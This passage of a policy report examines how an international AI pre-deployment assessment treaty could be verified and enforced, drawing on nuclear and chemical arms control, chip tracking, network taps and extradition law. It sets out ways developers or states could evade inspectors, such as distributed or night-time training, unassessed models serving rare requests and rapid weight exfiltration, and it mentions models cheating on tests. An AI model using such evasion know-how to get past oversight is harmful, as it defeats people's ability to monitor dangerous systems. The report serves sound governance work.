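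AI developers could object to inspections almost exactly as the United States did in 2001, when it rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. They could argue that a determined cheat could pass an inspection while honest companies exposed their trade secrets. The Soviet biological weapons programme, however, shows the danger of having no inspections. Visits under the protocol might not have found every secret laboratory, but a government would have had to hide its work from trained visitors as well as from satellites, which can't show what is inside a fermenter.

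### Counting missiles under New START

The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites because the Soviet government regarded inspections as espionage. Attitudes had changed by 1987, when the two countries agreed to ban a whole class of missile under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Each posted about 30 monitors outside a factory in the other's territory to check what left it, as Baker describes. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which it had detected through its own intelligence, and withdrew in 2019.

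New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The parties exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when a missile moved between bases or a bomber left service. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, after at least 32 hours' notice. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile, and the host crew removed its nose cone and placed covers over the warheads. The inspectors could then count the warheads without seeing how they were built.

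This worked well for nine years. The parties paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its war against Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though his government said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. American intelligence agencies could still watch Russian bases from space, but the United States could no longer inspect individual missiles to count their warheads.

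New START allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined to extend them and called for a new treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legal limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

### Three inspections or seven

No inspection system removes all doubt, so the parties to a treaty have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept three visits a year, while the Americans wanted seven.

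Neither figure came from a scientific calculation. If seismometers recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one of them was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. In practice they would have better chances, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. But no calculation could settle how good a chance of catching a test President Kennedy should require, or how much spying Khrushchev should accept in exchange for a ban.

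Both leaders also had to satisfy people at home. Kennedy needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, where many members already thought seven inspections were too few. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had indicated that three would be enough, and he had persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept that number. The governments never agreed on a number or on how inspections would work. In August 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without inspections. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which continued for decades.

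Monitoring has since become much better. Baker describes a network, designed to have 300 sensor stations, that was built for the later ban on all nuclear tests. It has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. But the governments had given up a possible agreement over a difference of four visits a year. Negotiators of an AI treaty would likewise have to decide how many undeclared systems or unreported tests they could tolerate, and a government that opposed the treaty could keep asking for more inspections.

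### How the four regimes compare

| Regime | What it limits | What states declare | Who inspects | Notice | Response to a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT and IAEA safeguards | Nuclear weapons in states that promised not to acquire them | Nuclear material and facilities, with more detail under an Additional Protocol | The IAEA | Usually at least 24 hours, with some surprise visits | The IAEA's board reports to the Security Council | Missed Iraq's secret programme, caught North Korea's false declaration, lost sight of Iran's enriched uranium |
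| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | Weapons, weapons plants and industrial plants handling listed chemicals | The OPCW | 48 or 120 hours for many industrial plants; 12 hours for a challenge inspection | Loss of rights, collective measures or referral to the UN | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria kept and used undeclared weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological agents without a peaceful justification | Voluntary annual reports | Nobody | None | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
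| New START (expired) | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, and their launchers | Numbers, types and locations of weapons | Each party inspected the other | At least 32 hours | Talks in a joint commission, then suspension or withdrawal | Inspections worked until 2020; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have the agency's safeguards system in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections to doing so. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while businesses use AI for many purposes. Uranium is a physical substance, but software is hard to detect and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology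 from the start. There is also no shared sense of AI's danger comparable to the shock that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can supply concepts, show which methods failed and make ambitious ideas seem less absurd. As a warning, she cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. One of the studies she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study also argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop weapons from spreading. The Chinese government might regard an AI treaty as an attempt to preserve an American lead, particularly if American officials wrote most of the tests.

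This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for copying an IAEA clause into an AI treaty, because the clause would have to work on the new technology. Concepts can also transfer badly. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors for rival states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by being able to attack each other's critical AI infrastructure. After what happened in Iran, a state facing that threat might well refuse to disclose where its infrastructure is.

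Baker gives a more practical reply by basing the comparison on chips instead of software. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, which inspectors can find and count. He argues that if engineers develop secure ways to check these chips without exposing their users' secrets, the remaining problems would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. He also notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so states could begin with a limited system and expand it. Some of the scholars Hatz reviews accept the comparison between chips and uranium but see limits to it. Chips are easier to hide because they aren't radioactive. And once a developer has trained a model, somebody can copy its weights and send the copy abroad, which nobody can do with enriched uranium.

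Scher concedes many of the critics' points and adds that the most useful AI systems are also the most dangerous. He compares the roughly $10 billion market for the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock value. This exaggerates the gap by comparing sales with share value, but AI companies clearly have more money at stake. Scher claims only that states have done similar things "to some extent", and that this should stop people from dismissing AI treaties out of hand. The record supports that claim. He also argues that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies. That would be an excellent reason for restraint if governments believed it, but many don't.

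War on the Rocks calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can learn from arms control how to balance inspection against secrecy, but some nuclear treaties also depended on rough equality between rivals who could destroy each other, and there may be no such equality in the AI race.

### Counting weapons and judging products

A treaty on pre-deployment assessment would differ from arms treaties more in what inspectors had to decide about an AI system than in whether they could find it, which is the question critics concentrate on. A New START inspector counted warheads, and an OPCW inspector checks whether a plant contains a banned chemical. An IAEA safeguards inspector compares 101 kg of plutonium with a declared 110 kg and leaves the reactor's safety to the national regulator. These inspectors know what they are looking for, even when they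 disagree about a measurement or suspect concealment.

An AI assessor would have to judge whether a product is safe enough to use, and competent assessors can disagree about that after running the same tests. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. If a British institute approved that model and a Japanese one refused it, neither government would necessarily have broken the treaty. Under New START, by contrast, a country with 1,600 deployed warheads was over the limit regardless of how its officials judged the danger.

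The Biological Weapons Convention most resembles an assessment treaty in that its central rule depends on an activity's purpose, not simply on the presence of a substance. The convention's history is discouraging, but an assessment treaty could avoid some of the same trouble by defining a breach through facts that inspectors can check: whether the developer gave notice, whether qualified assessors tested the model, and whether the company waited for their decision before deployment. Parties could then treat a missing assessment as a violation and send a disputed one to a second institute.

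## Could compliance with an AI assessment duty be verified?

It may look easy to check whether a developer gave notice, had its system tested and waited for a decision. But the evidence would come from the developer's own government, so other states would want to check three things for themselves:

- that the government declared every covered system on its territory,
- that the assessment took place as described and its results are genuine,
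- that the system in use is the one the assessors examined.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in a similar way and point out that a government set on cheating would exploit the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing a swapped model but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, it would build the data centre.

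### How many chips a secret run needs

Most verification proposals concentrate on chips, because code and data are easy to copy and hide. The draft on If Anyone Builds It rates Nvidia's H100 at 990 teraFLOP/s, or 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 40% of that speed. With 10,000 of them, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take

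10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

With 16 chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, even 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

(Scher and colleagues' figure of two years corresponds to the same chips running at their full rated speed.)

A government willing to train for six months could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with about 1,600 H100s. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $48 million. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw just over 2 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories use. Repeating Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 80,000 chips and more than 100 megawatts, which is much harder to disguise. A treaty with a high compute threshold is therefore easier to verify than one with a low threshold, but it covers fewer dangerous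 systems.

The chips don't have to be in one place. Suppose the government splits its 1,600 H100s into 100 groups of 16 and puts each group in a different building. Under the web draft, chips networked to work on one job count as a single cluster, so the government would still have to declare them. But an inspector who entered one of the buildings would find only two ordinary servers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they can, verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

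Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If efficiency improved threefold a year, within three years 16 H100s would be enough to train the equivalent of today's 10²⁵ FLOP model, and the training would take less than two years. Baker and colleagues conclude that nobody can prevent such violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to keep the newest systems under observation while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do.

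### Finding undeclared chips

The web draft starts with a register of chips. Article V gives each state 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it to a declared site and list its chips by type, quantity, location and, where available, serial number. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give ISIA, the agency the draft would create, 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chips, so that officials could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working ones until the agency certified their destruction. Otherwise a company could write off 1,000 chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

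Officials can track new chips fairly easily because few factories make them. Under Article VI, the agency would monitor each chip from fabrication to installation, and a factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a register missed 1% of two million chips, those 20,000 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 15 days.

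Governments can look for missing chips without the suspected state's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, five of which need little or no access: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. An infrared satellite image can show waste heat from a building with no obvious reason to produce it. Customs records can show more chips entering a region than its declared data centres could use.

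Wasil and colleagues also describe how a state could defeat each method. It could build underground and pump the heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power station, buy chips through shell companies or use older ones. These measures cost money and involve more people, any of whom might reveal the secret. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a government that builds a data centre under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees could report the project.

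Employees are useful for this because training a frontier model takes so many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

If each of 20 carefully chosen people had a 1% chance of revealing a secret project, the chance that at least one would reveal it is only 18%. The 1% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues who fear the same secret police don't. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, which would make secrets easier to keep.

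Money and protection could encourage people to report violations. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected through their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Article X of the web draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would oblige states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Inspectors could also find unreported violations by interviewing staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to keep a whistleblower away from inspectors.

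### MIRI's challenge inspections

If somebody reports a hidden data centre, Article X lets ISIA inspect the site. A majority of the agency's executive council would have to approve, which is a stricter requirement than the Chemical Weapons Convention's. The suspected state would then have 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors would come from lists prepared in advance, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would have to accept them.

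A government probably couldn't secretly remove 200 servers full of chips within 24 hours, but it could easily remove a model. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes in 16-bit format, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors might therefore find an undeclared data centre but never learn what had run there.

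The agency could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state, though a majority of the council could change the limit. If a country had 2,000 buildings with enough power for a hidden cluster and one of them contained it, 20 random visits would have a 1% chance of finding it. Like the IAEA, the agency would therefore depend on tips, and 20 visits a year would be a lot if they were based on good ones.

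### Secret runs in declared data centres

A government might be able to cheat without hiding any chips. It could declare a data centre, say that the chips there answer customers' questions, and use them to train an undeclared model at night. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside laboratory and data-centre staff could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Their presence would raise the risk of being caught, but inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them. Wasil and colleagues think that to detect unauthorised training, data-centre inspections would probably need chips that keep activity logs.

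Article VII of the web draft would combine inspectors with cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, features built into chips, and the operator's declarations. The agency could rerun some declared work at its own facility. It could slow the connections between chips so that the chips could run finished models but not train large new ones. If the agency still lacked enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. That rule would be severe in the early years, when the agency's methods were least reliable.

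Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors use power measurements to estimate how much computation the chips did, then subtract the declared work. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If the estimate could be wrong by 10%, inspectors could miss a complete undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations.

Network taps, devices that record data passing through a cable, could provide more detail. Inspectors could compare the pattern of traffic between chips with the declared work. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that owners could fit taps to any existing AI data centre. Baker and colleagues agree that owners can retrofit some versions, but say the strongest would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

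### Checking that an assessment was genuine

Inspectors could check whether a model is identical to the assessed one by comparing the two models' cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes. A standard program turns the file containing a model's weights into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash. Software companies already use this method to show that a download is intact.

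An assessor would include the fingerprint of the model it tested in its report to the international body. If another government doubted the results, a second institute could ask for the model, check that its fingerprint matched and repeat the tests. The developer could not quietly substitute a safer model, because no known method can produce a different file with the same fingerprint.

The developer might still refuse to give its weights to a foreign institute, and the institute might refuse to show the developer its test questions. Confidential computing could help both sides. A chip with this feature keeps a program and its data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. It then signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AISI has used existing versions of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined,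 a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

The pilot shows that the idea works between partners who trust each other reasonably well, but hostile governments would be a much harder test. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions, partly because lone researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated security features in chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. An intelligence service would have far more time and equipment, and it might also control the factory that made the chip.

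Confidential computing protects secrets best when it outputs very little information, ideally just "pass" or "fail". That is enough to check whether a model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not to judge whether a system is safe. AISI's staff read the records of hacking tests because models cheat, which a pass-or-fail result would not have revealed. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in physical isolation, or that AI auditors could read everything and then have their memories wiped. But AI auditors may not be reliable enough, and other governments would have to trust them too.

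In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think that ideal international rules might make development and deployment depend on approval of a safety case, but they use compute thresholds as a proxy because researchers understand AI safety so poorly. A treaty on pre-deployment assessment can't use that proxy, so its inspectors could confirm which tests somebody ran but not that the tests were good enough.

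Assessors may also need to know how a developer trained its model, for example whether it used data that taught the model to recognise tests. They could check the developer's account by rerunning parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals. The assessors would choose a few intervals at random, start from the copy saved at the beginning of each, and see whether the declared data and code produced the next copy. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take 1,000 H100s about three days. Researchers have published methods for this, but a determined developer may be able to fake some of the saved copies. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an open problem.

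### Checking that the approved model is the one in use

A developer could have a cautious model assessed and then give customers a more capable one. A fingerprint of the approved model's file would not reveal this, because the developer could keep that file on a disk and run a different model.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could use records of this kind to check that a company runs only approved models. Together, the designs would work roughly like this:

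1. The taps make a fingerprint of each prompt and each answer as it passes.
2. The inspectors later choose some of these fingerprints at random.
3. The developer sends the original prompts and answers to a secure computing facility, which checks that they match the fingerprints.
4. The facility gives the same prompts to the approved model and compares the answers.

If a developer used an unassessed model for 1% of requests, checking 500 random exchanges would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of catching it. If it used that model for one request in 100,000, the same check would have a 0.5% chance. Such checks would make it hard for a developer to secretly run a commercial service on an unassessed model, but it could use one for a few cyberattacks without much risk of detection.

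Comparing answers is also complicated by the way chips do arithmetic. They round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result slightly, so a model may answer the same prompt in two different ways. Engineers have made individual models give exactly repeatable answers, but doing this for every model and training run in a large data centre would mean controlling all the software, and one update could make results vary again. If inspectors accept small differences instead, they have to decide how large a difference suggests that a different model was used.

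Internal use is a bigger gap in verification, because when a company's AI agents write code and start training runs inside one data centre, much of their traffic may never leave it. Inspectors would then need taps between servers or between chips. Verification would also require a fingerprint of the software around the model, since a developer could switch off the filters in that software without changing the model's weights. MIRI's design covers this software as well as the model.

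Chips could provide evidence of compliance through hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a certificate identifying the model and inputs that produced an output. Baker and colleagues report that developers have released a limited open-source version. A complete version would also have to stop the owner from deleting unfavorable certificates or turning attestation off. If existing chips proved too insecure, owners might have to replace them, which would cost about $120 billion for four million H100s.

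### What works now and what is still a design

The table gives the position of each method, based mainly on Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of model weights | Two files are identical | In everyday use for other software |
| Chip register and tracking from factory to scrap | Where chips are | Customs and nuclear precedents exist; states would have to trace old chips |
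| Whistleblowers and interviews | A violation of almost any kind | Usable soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Confidential evaluation | A secret test ran on a particular model | Piloted by AISI; current hardware is probably breakable |
| Signed certificates from chips | Which model produced an output | Limited version exists; a complete record is only a design |
| Partial rerunning | Declared training took place | Methods published; protection against fakes is incomplete |
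| Network taps and power sensors | Declared work matches actual use | Mostly designs; data centres would need new equipment |
| Neutral data centre for secret checks | A model or record follows the rules | Proposed |

Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that hardware-based methods in particular might need more research and that nobody had yet established how well some of them worked. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually check compliance by itself. They expect the three that depend on people to be available soonest, and think cheats could probably get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

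Harack and colleagues, who give the most definite timetable, judge that agreements to regulate computation in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. That would mean 2030 even if governments had begun when the report appeared in July 2025. But they think a focused project might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring could require a device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean millions of devices. A fair reading of both seems to be that monitoring could cover a few data centres within months and reach worldwide coverage by 2030, if governments pay for it.

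They had hardly begun to pay in 2025. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of hardware designs and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a broader group. These estimates also come from a small field. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, and the one by Baker and colleagues is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

The 2026 work offers better designs more than evidence from trials. Cankaya and colleagues' proposal would give inspectors a record of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. But an April version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not cover undeclared chips or whether declared work follows the rules. An AI treaty would have to address both. The next useful step would be for two governments to fit the equipment to one working data centre and invite hackers to defeat it.

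### Assurance and secrecy

Better equipment might not make governments more willing to accept verification. In August 2026 War on the Rocks argued that each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might need to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power in a crisis and which sites do military work.

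Even if a government reported only totals, a rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could store the reports until it had a better model to analyse them. If a government withholds more to protect itself, opponents of the treaty can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections. A War on the Rocks article therefore proposes that the inspected state be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Whether this would work against another state is still conjecture, according to the article.

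Harack and colleagues designed their system with this conflict in mind. A company would publish only fingerprints of its models, code and data. When inspectors wanted to check something, the company would send the originals to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and guarded together. Secret tests would run there, and only the results would leave. Harack (2026) later argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

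This is a good answer to War on the Rocks when the question is narrow. An inspector could learn that a laboratory had used only approved models without seeing any of its code. The parties could hide the pace of experiments by requiring one report a month in a fixed format, regardless of how much the laboratory had done. But monthly reports would give less warning, because a rival could begin a 29-day training run just after one report and finish it before the next.

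The design does less to protect other information. The parties would still need to know where large clusters are, and Iran's experience gives them reason to worry about disclosing this. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and exploring portable ones that armed forces could move to undisclosed places after inspection. The neutral data centre would also be a target for intelligence agencies, because it could hold the weights of leading American and Chinese models in one building during a test.

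An assessment treaty would also require states to tell each other what their systems can do, whereas the agreement War on the Rocks examines would only have them declare and monitor large training runs. If an American institute reported that a new model could break into hardened networks, Chinese officials would learn something valuable even if the secure facility worked perfectly. The parties could limit what they reveal by sharing sensitive results late or only as broad levels of danger.

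Disclosure could increase in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who finds something ambiguous could ask for clarification, then investigate a specific point, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a pause. Most laboratories would then reveal very little in most years. A treaty would need to say what evidence justifies each step, because a government could otherwise use a weak suspicion as a pretext to learn a competitor's methods.

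Before any of the new hardware is ready, states could require each developer to send the fingerprint of every assessed model to the international body and keep an encrypted copy of the model. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing, and the weights would stay with the company. If inspectors later had a secure way to examine the weights, they could check old assessments, which would be impossible if the developer had deleted the models.

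## How would extradition for violations work?

Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect to another state for trial. If a company deployed an unassessed system and the executive responsible moved abroad, her new country would normally have to extradite her only if it had accepted that duty in a treaty, because general international law does not impose one. Its own law would usually have to allow the extradition as well.

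An extradite-or-prosecute duty works in five steps:

1. The treaty defines the offence.
2. Each party makes it a crime in its own law. Many extradition agreements cover only offences that carry at least a year in prison, so California's AI law, with its civil penalties, would not qualify.
3. Each party gives its courts jurisdiction over offences on its territory, offences by its nationals abroad, and suspects it finds on its territory and does not extradite.
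4. Police arrest the suspect, and the government tells the other states concerned.
5. The government extradites the suspect or submits the case to its own prosecutors.

The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking supplied the standard wording for cases where a state does not extradite a suspect. The state must submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever", whether or not the offence took place on its territory. The prosecutors handle it like any other serious crime, so they can drop it before trial if the evidence is weak.

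### Three possible offences

The draft on If Anyone Builds It protects people who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres, evasion of verification or false declarations. Drafters could turn that list into crimes. For a treaty on pre-deployment assessment, three would cover most of the ground:

- Unassessed deployment: putting a covered system into use, or authorising somebody else to do so, while knowing that the required assessment is not complete.
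- False reporting: knowingly giving an assessor, national authority or the international body false information that could change its decision, or knowingly withholding such information.
- Concealed training: knowingly hiding a training run that the developer had to declare, for example by splitting it between sites or using unregistered chips.

False reporting would be the easiest to add to national law, because most countries already punish people who lie to regulators.

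These offences do not require anyone to be harmed, which avoids a problem that dominates writing about AI and crime. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that a conviction generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. An AI system's unpredictable behaviour can make it hard to connect the harm to anybody's intention. If someone deployed an unassessed system, a prosecutor would have to prove only what that person did and knew.

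European work on AI and criminal law has mostly been about harm. In December 2019 the Council of Europe asked a working group to study a possible convention on the subject, with particular attention to automated driving, according to *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021). A Council of Europe paper (2024) still discussed cases such as a driver who neglects to update an automated car. This work would not help much in the case of an executive who hides a training run.

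Drafters also need to keep the offences narrow. To carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Congress made it a federal crime to use a chemical weapon, and defined the term broadly enough to cover many ordinary poisons. Prosecutors used the law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned Bond's conviction, holding that Congress had not meant to cover a local assault like hers. An AI law that punished anyone who "used" an unassessed system could catch a student who experimented with a leaked model.

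### How much the suspect must have known

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below a threshold of 10²⁵. The chief executive signs a statement that the system is not covered. Engineers then apply reinforcement learning, during which the model writes 4 trillion tokens. That adds at least

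2 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and takes the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵. The company then deploys the model without an assessment.

If the offence requires knowledge, the chief executive is innocent unless she learned of the extra computation. If recklessness is enough, she could be guilty because she knew the total might have crossed the threshold and chose not to ask. Under strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, she is guilty whatever she knew.

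*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers where the risk is systemic, and intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. It rules out holding AI agents responsible. Strict liability may be reasonable for a fine a company pays at home, but it would be a poor basis for extradition, because a foreign judge would have to detain somebody, perhaps for months, over what might be an honest calculation error. Drafters could instead require knowledge and treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as many legal systems already do in some form.

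The definitions in the draft on If Anyone Builds It instead provide that anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That assumption may be workable when governments are deciding whether to inspect a site. In a criminal trial, however, it would relieve the prosecution of proving the defendant's purpose, and courts that protect the presumption of innocence would probably refuse to apply it. The problem would be especially serious if states followed a suggestion in the notes to *Article IX* to explore treating a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, because the assumption would then supply the most important part of the proof for a very grave charge.

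### People inside a company, and the company itself

Dozens of employees may contribute to a secret training run. One engineer might start it, another might hide the power bill, and a director might approve the budget without asking what it is for. Prosecuting all of them would be harsh and would discourage them from giving evidence. A treaty could focus prosecution on people who ordered or authorised the offence or knowingly gave substantial help, and protect junior staff who reported it promptly.

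Senior managers may say that nobody told them about a violation. A rule for civilian superiors in the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) could be useful here. They can be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew of them, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and did not take reasonable steps to stop them. That standard would probably cover a manager who read a warning and told staff to stop putting such things in writing, but not one who failed to read one report among thousands.

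An AI statute could also require a named officer to sign the compute estimate and the assessment summary, so that prosecutors would know whom to question. A 2002 American law, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can get up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is wilful.

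Extradition applies only to people, so no government can hand over a company such as OpenAI or Mistral. If its executives are extradited, the company may carry on under new ones. Treaties on terrorist financing and bribery therefore also require states to hold companies liable, through criminal, civil or administrative penalties. A fine works best where the company has money or customers, since courts usually won't enforce another country's criminal fines unless a treaty requires them to.

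Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, worries that a company could develop AI unlawfully in one country and profit from it in another. He calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", and points out that no single country can reasonably review everything a company does elsewhere. Arresting an executive would not close the loophole unless the parties also agreed to keep the unlawfully developed system off their markets.

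### What existing treaties require

Arms treaties often don't require extradition. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no criminal provisions. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to pass criminal laws against whatever the treaty forbids states to do, and to apply them to its own nationals anywhere in the world. Parties must also give one another legal assistance, such as evidence and witness statements, but they don't have to extradite anyone. Almost 30 years after the convention took effect, dozens of parties still lack laws covering everything the article requires.

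The case of Frans van Anraat shows why a duty to extradite or prosecute matters. In the 1980s van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq thousands of tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Italian police arrested him in Milan in 1989 at the request of the United States, but Italy released him after about two months and he fled to Iraq, where he lived until 2003. Dutch prosecutors charged him after he returned to the Netherlands, and in 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. If Italy had been obliged to extradite or prosecute him, he might have been tried 15 years earlier.

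UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member without ratification. It requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit private groups and individuals from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but it does not require extradition. The Council could in theory pass a similar resolution for AI, but the United States or China could veto it, and many governments would resent fifteen states dictating a criminal law to them.

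The nuclear terrorism convention of 2005 and the earlier convention on nuclear material both impose the full duty to extradite or prosecute. The latter covers crimes such as stealing nuclear material, or handling it without authority in a way that causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. An AI treaty would require the same cooperation against someone who had skipped an assessment, possibly of a system that would have passed, and many governments would find that excessive.

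The OECD's 1997 convention on bribing foreign officials is a closer precedent, from business crime. It makes this bribery an extraditable offence between its parties. A party that refuses to extradite a suspect solely because he is its national must submit the case to its own prosecutors. Most defendants in foreign bribery cases are businesspeople accused of paying bribes to win contracts. States were evidently willing to accept extradition for a non-violent corporate offence, although most of them already punished bribery at home.

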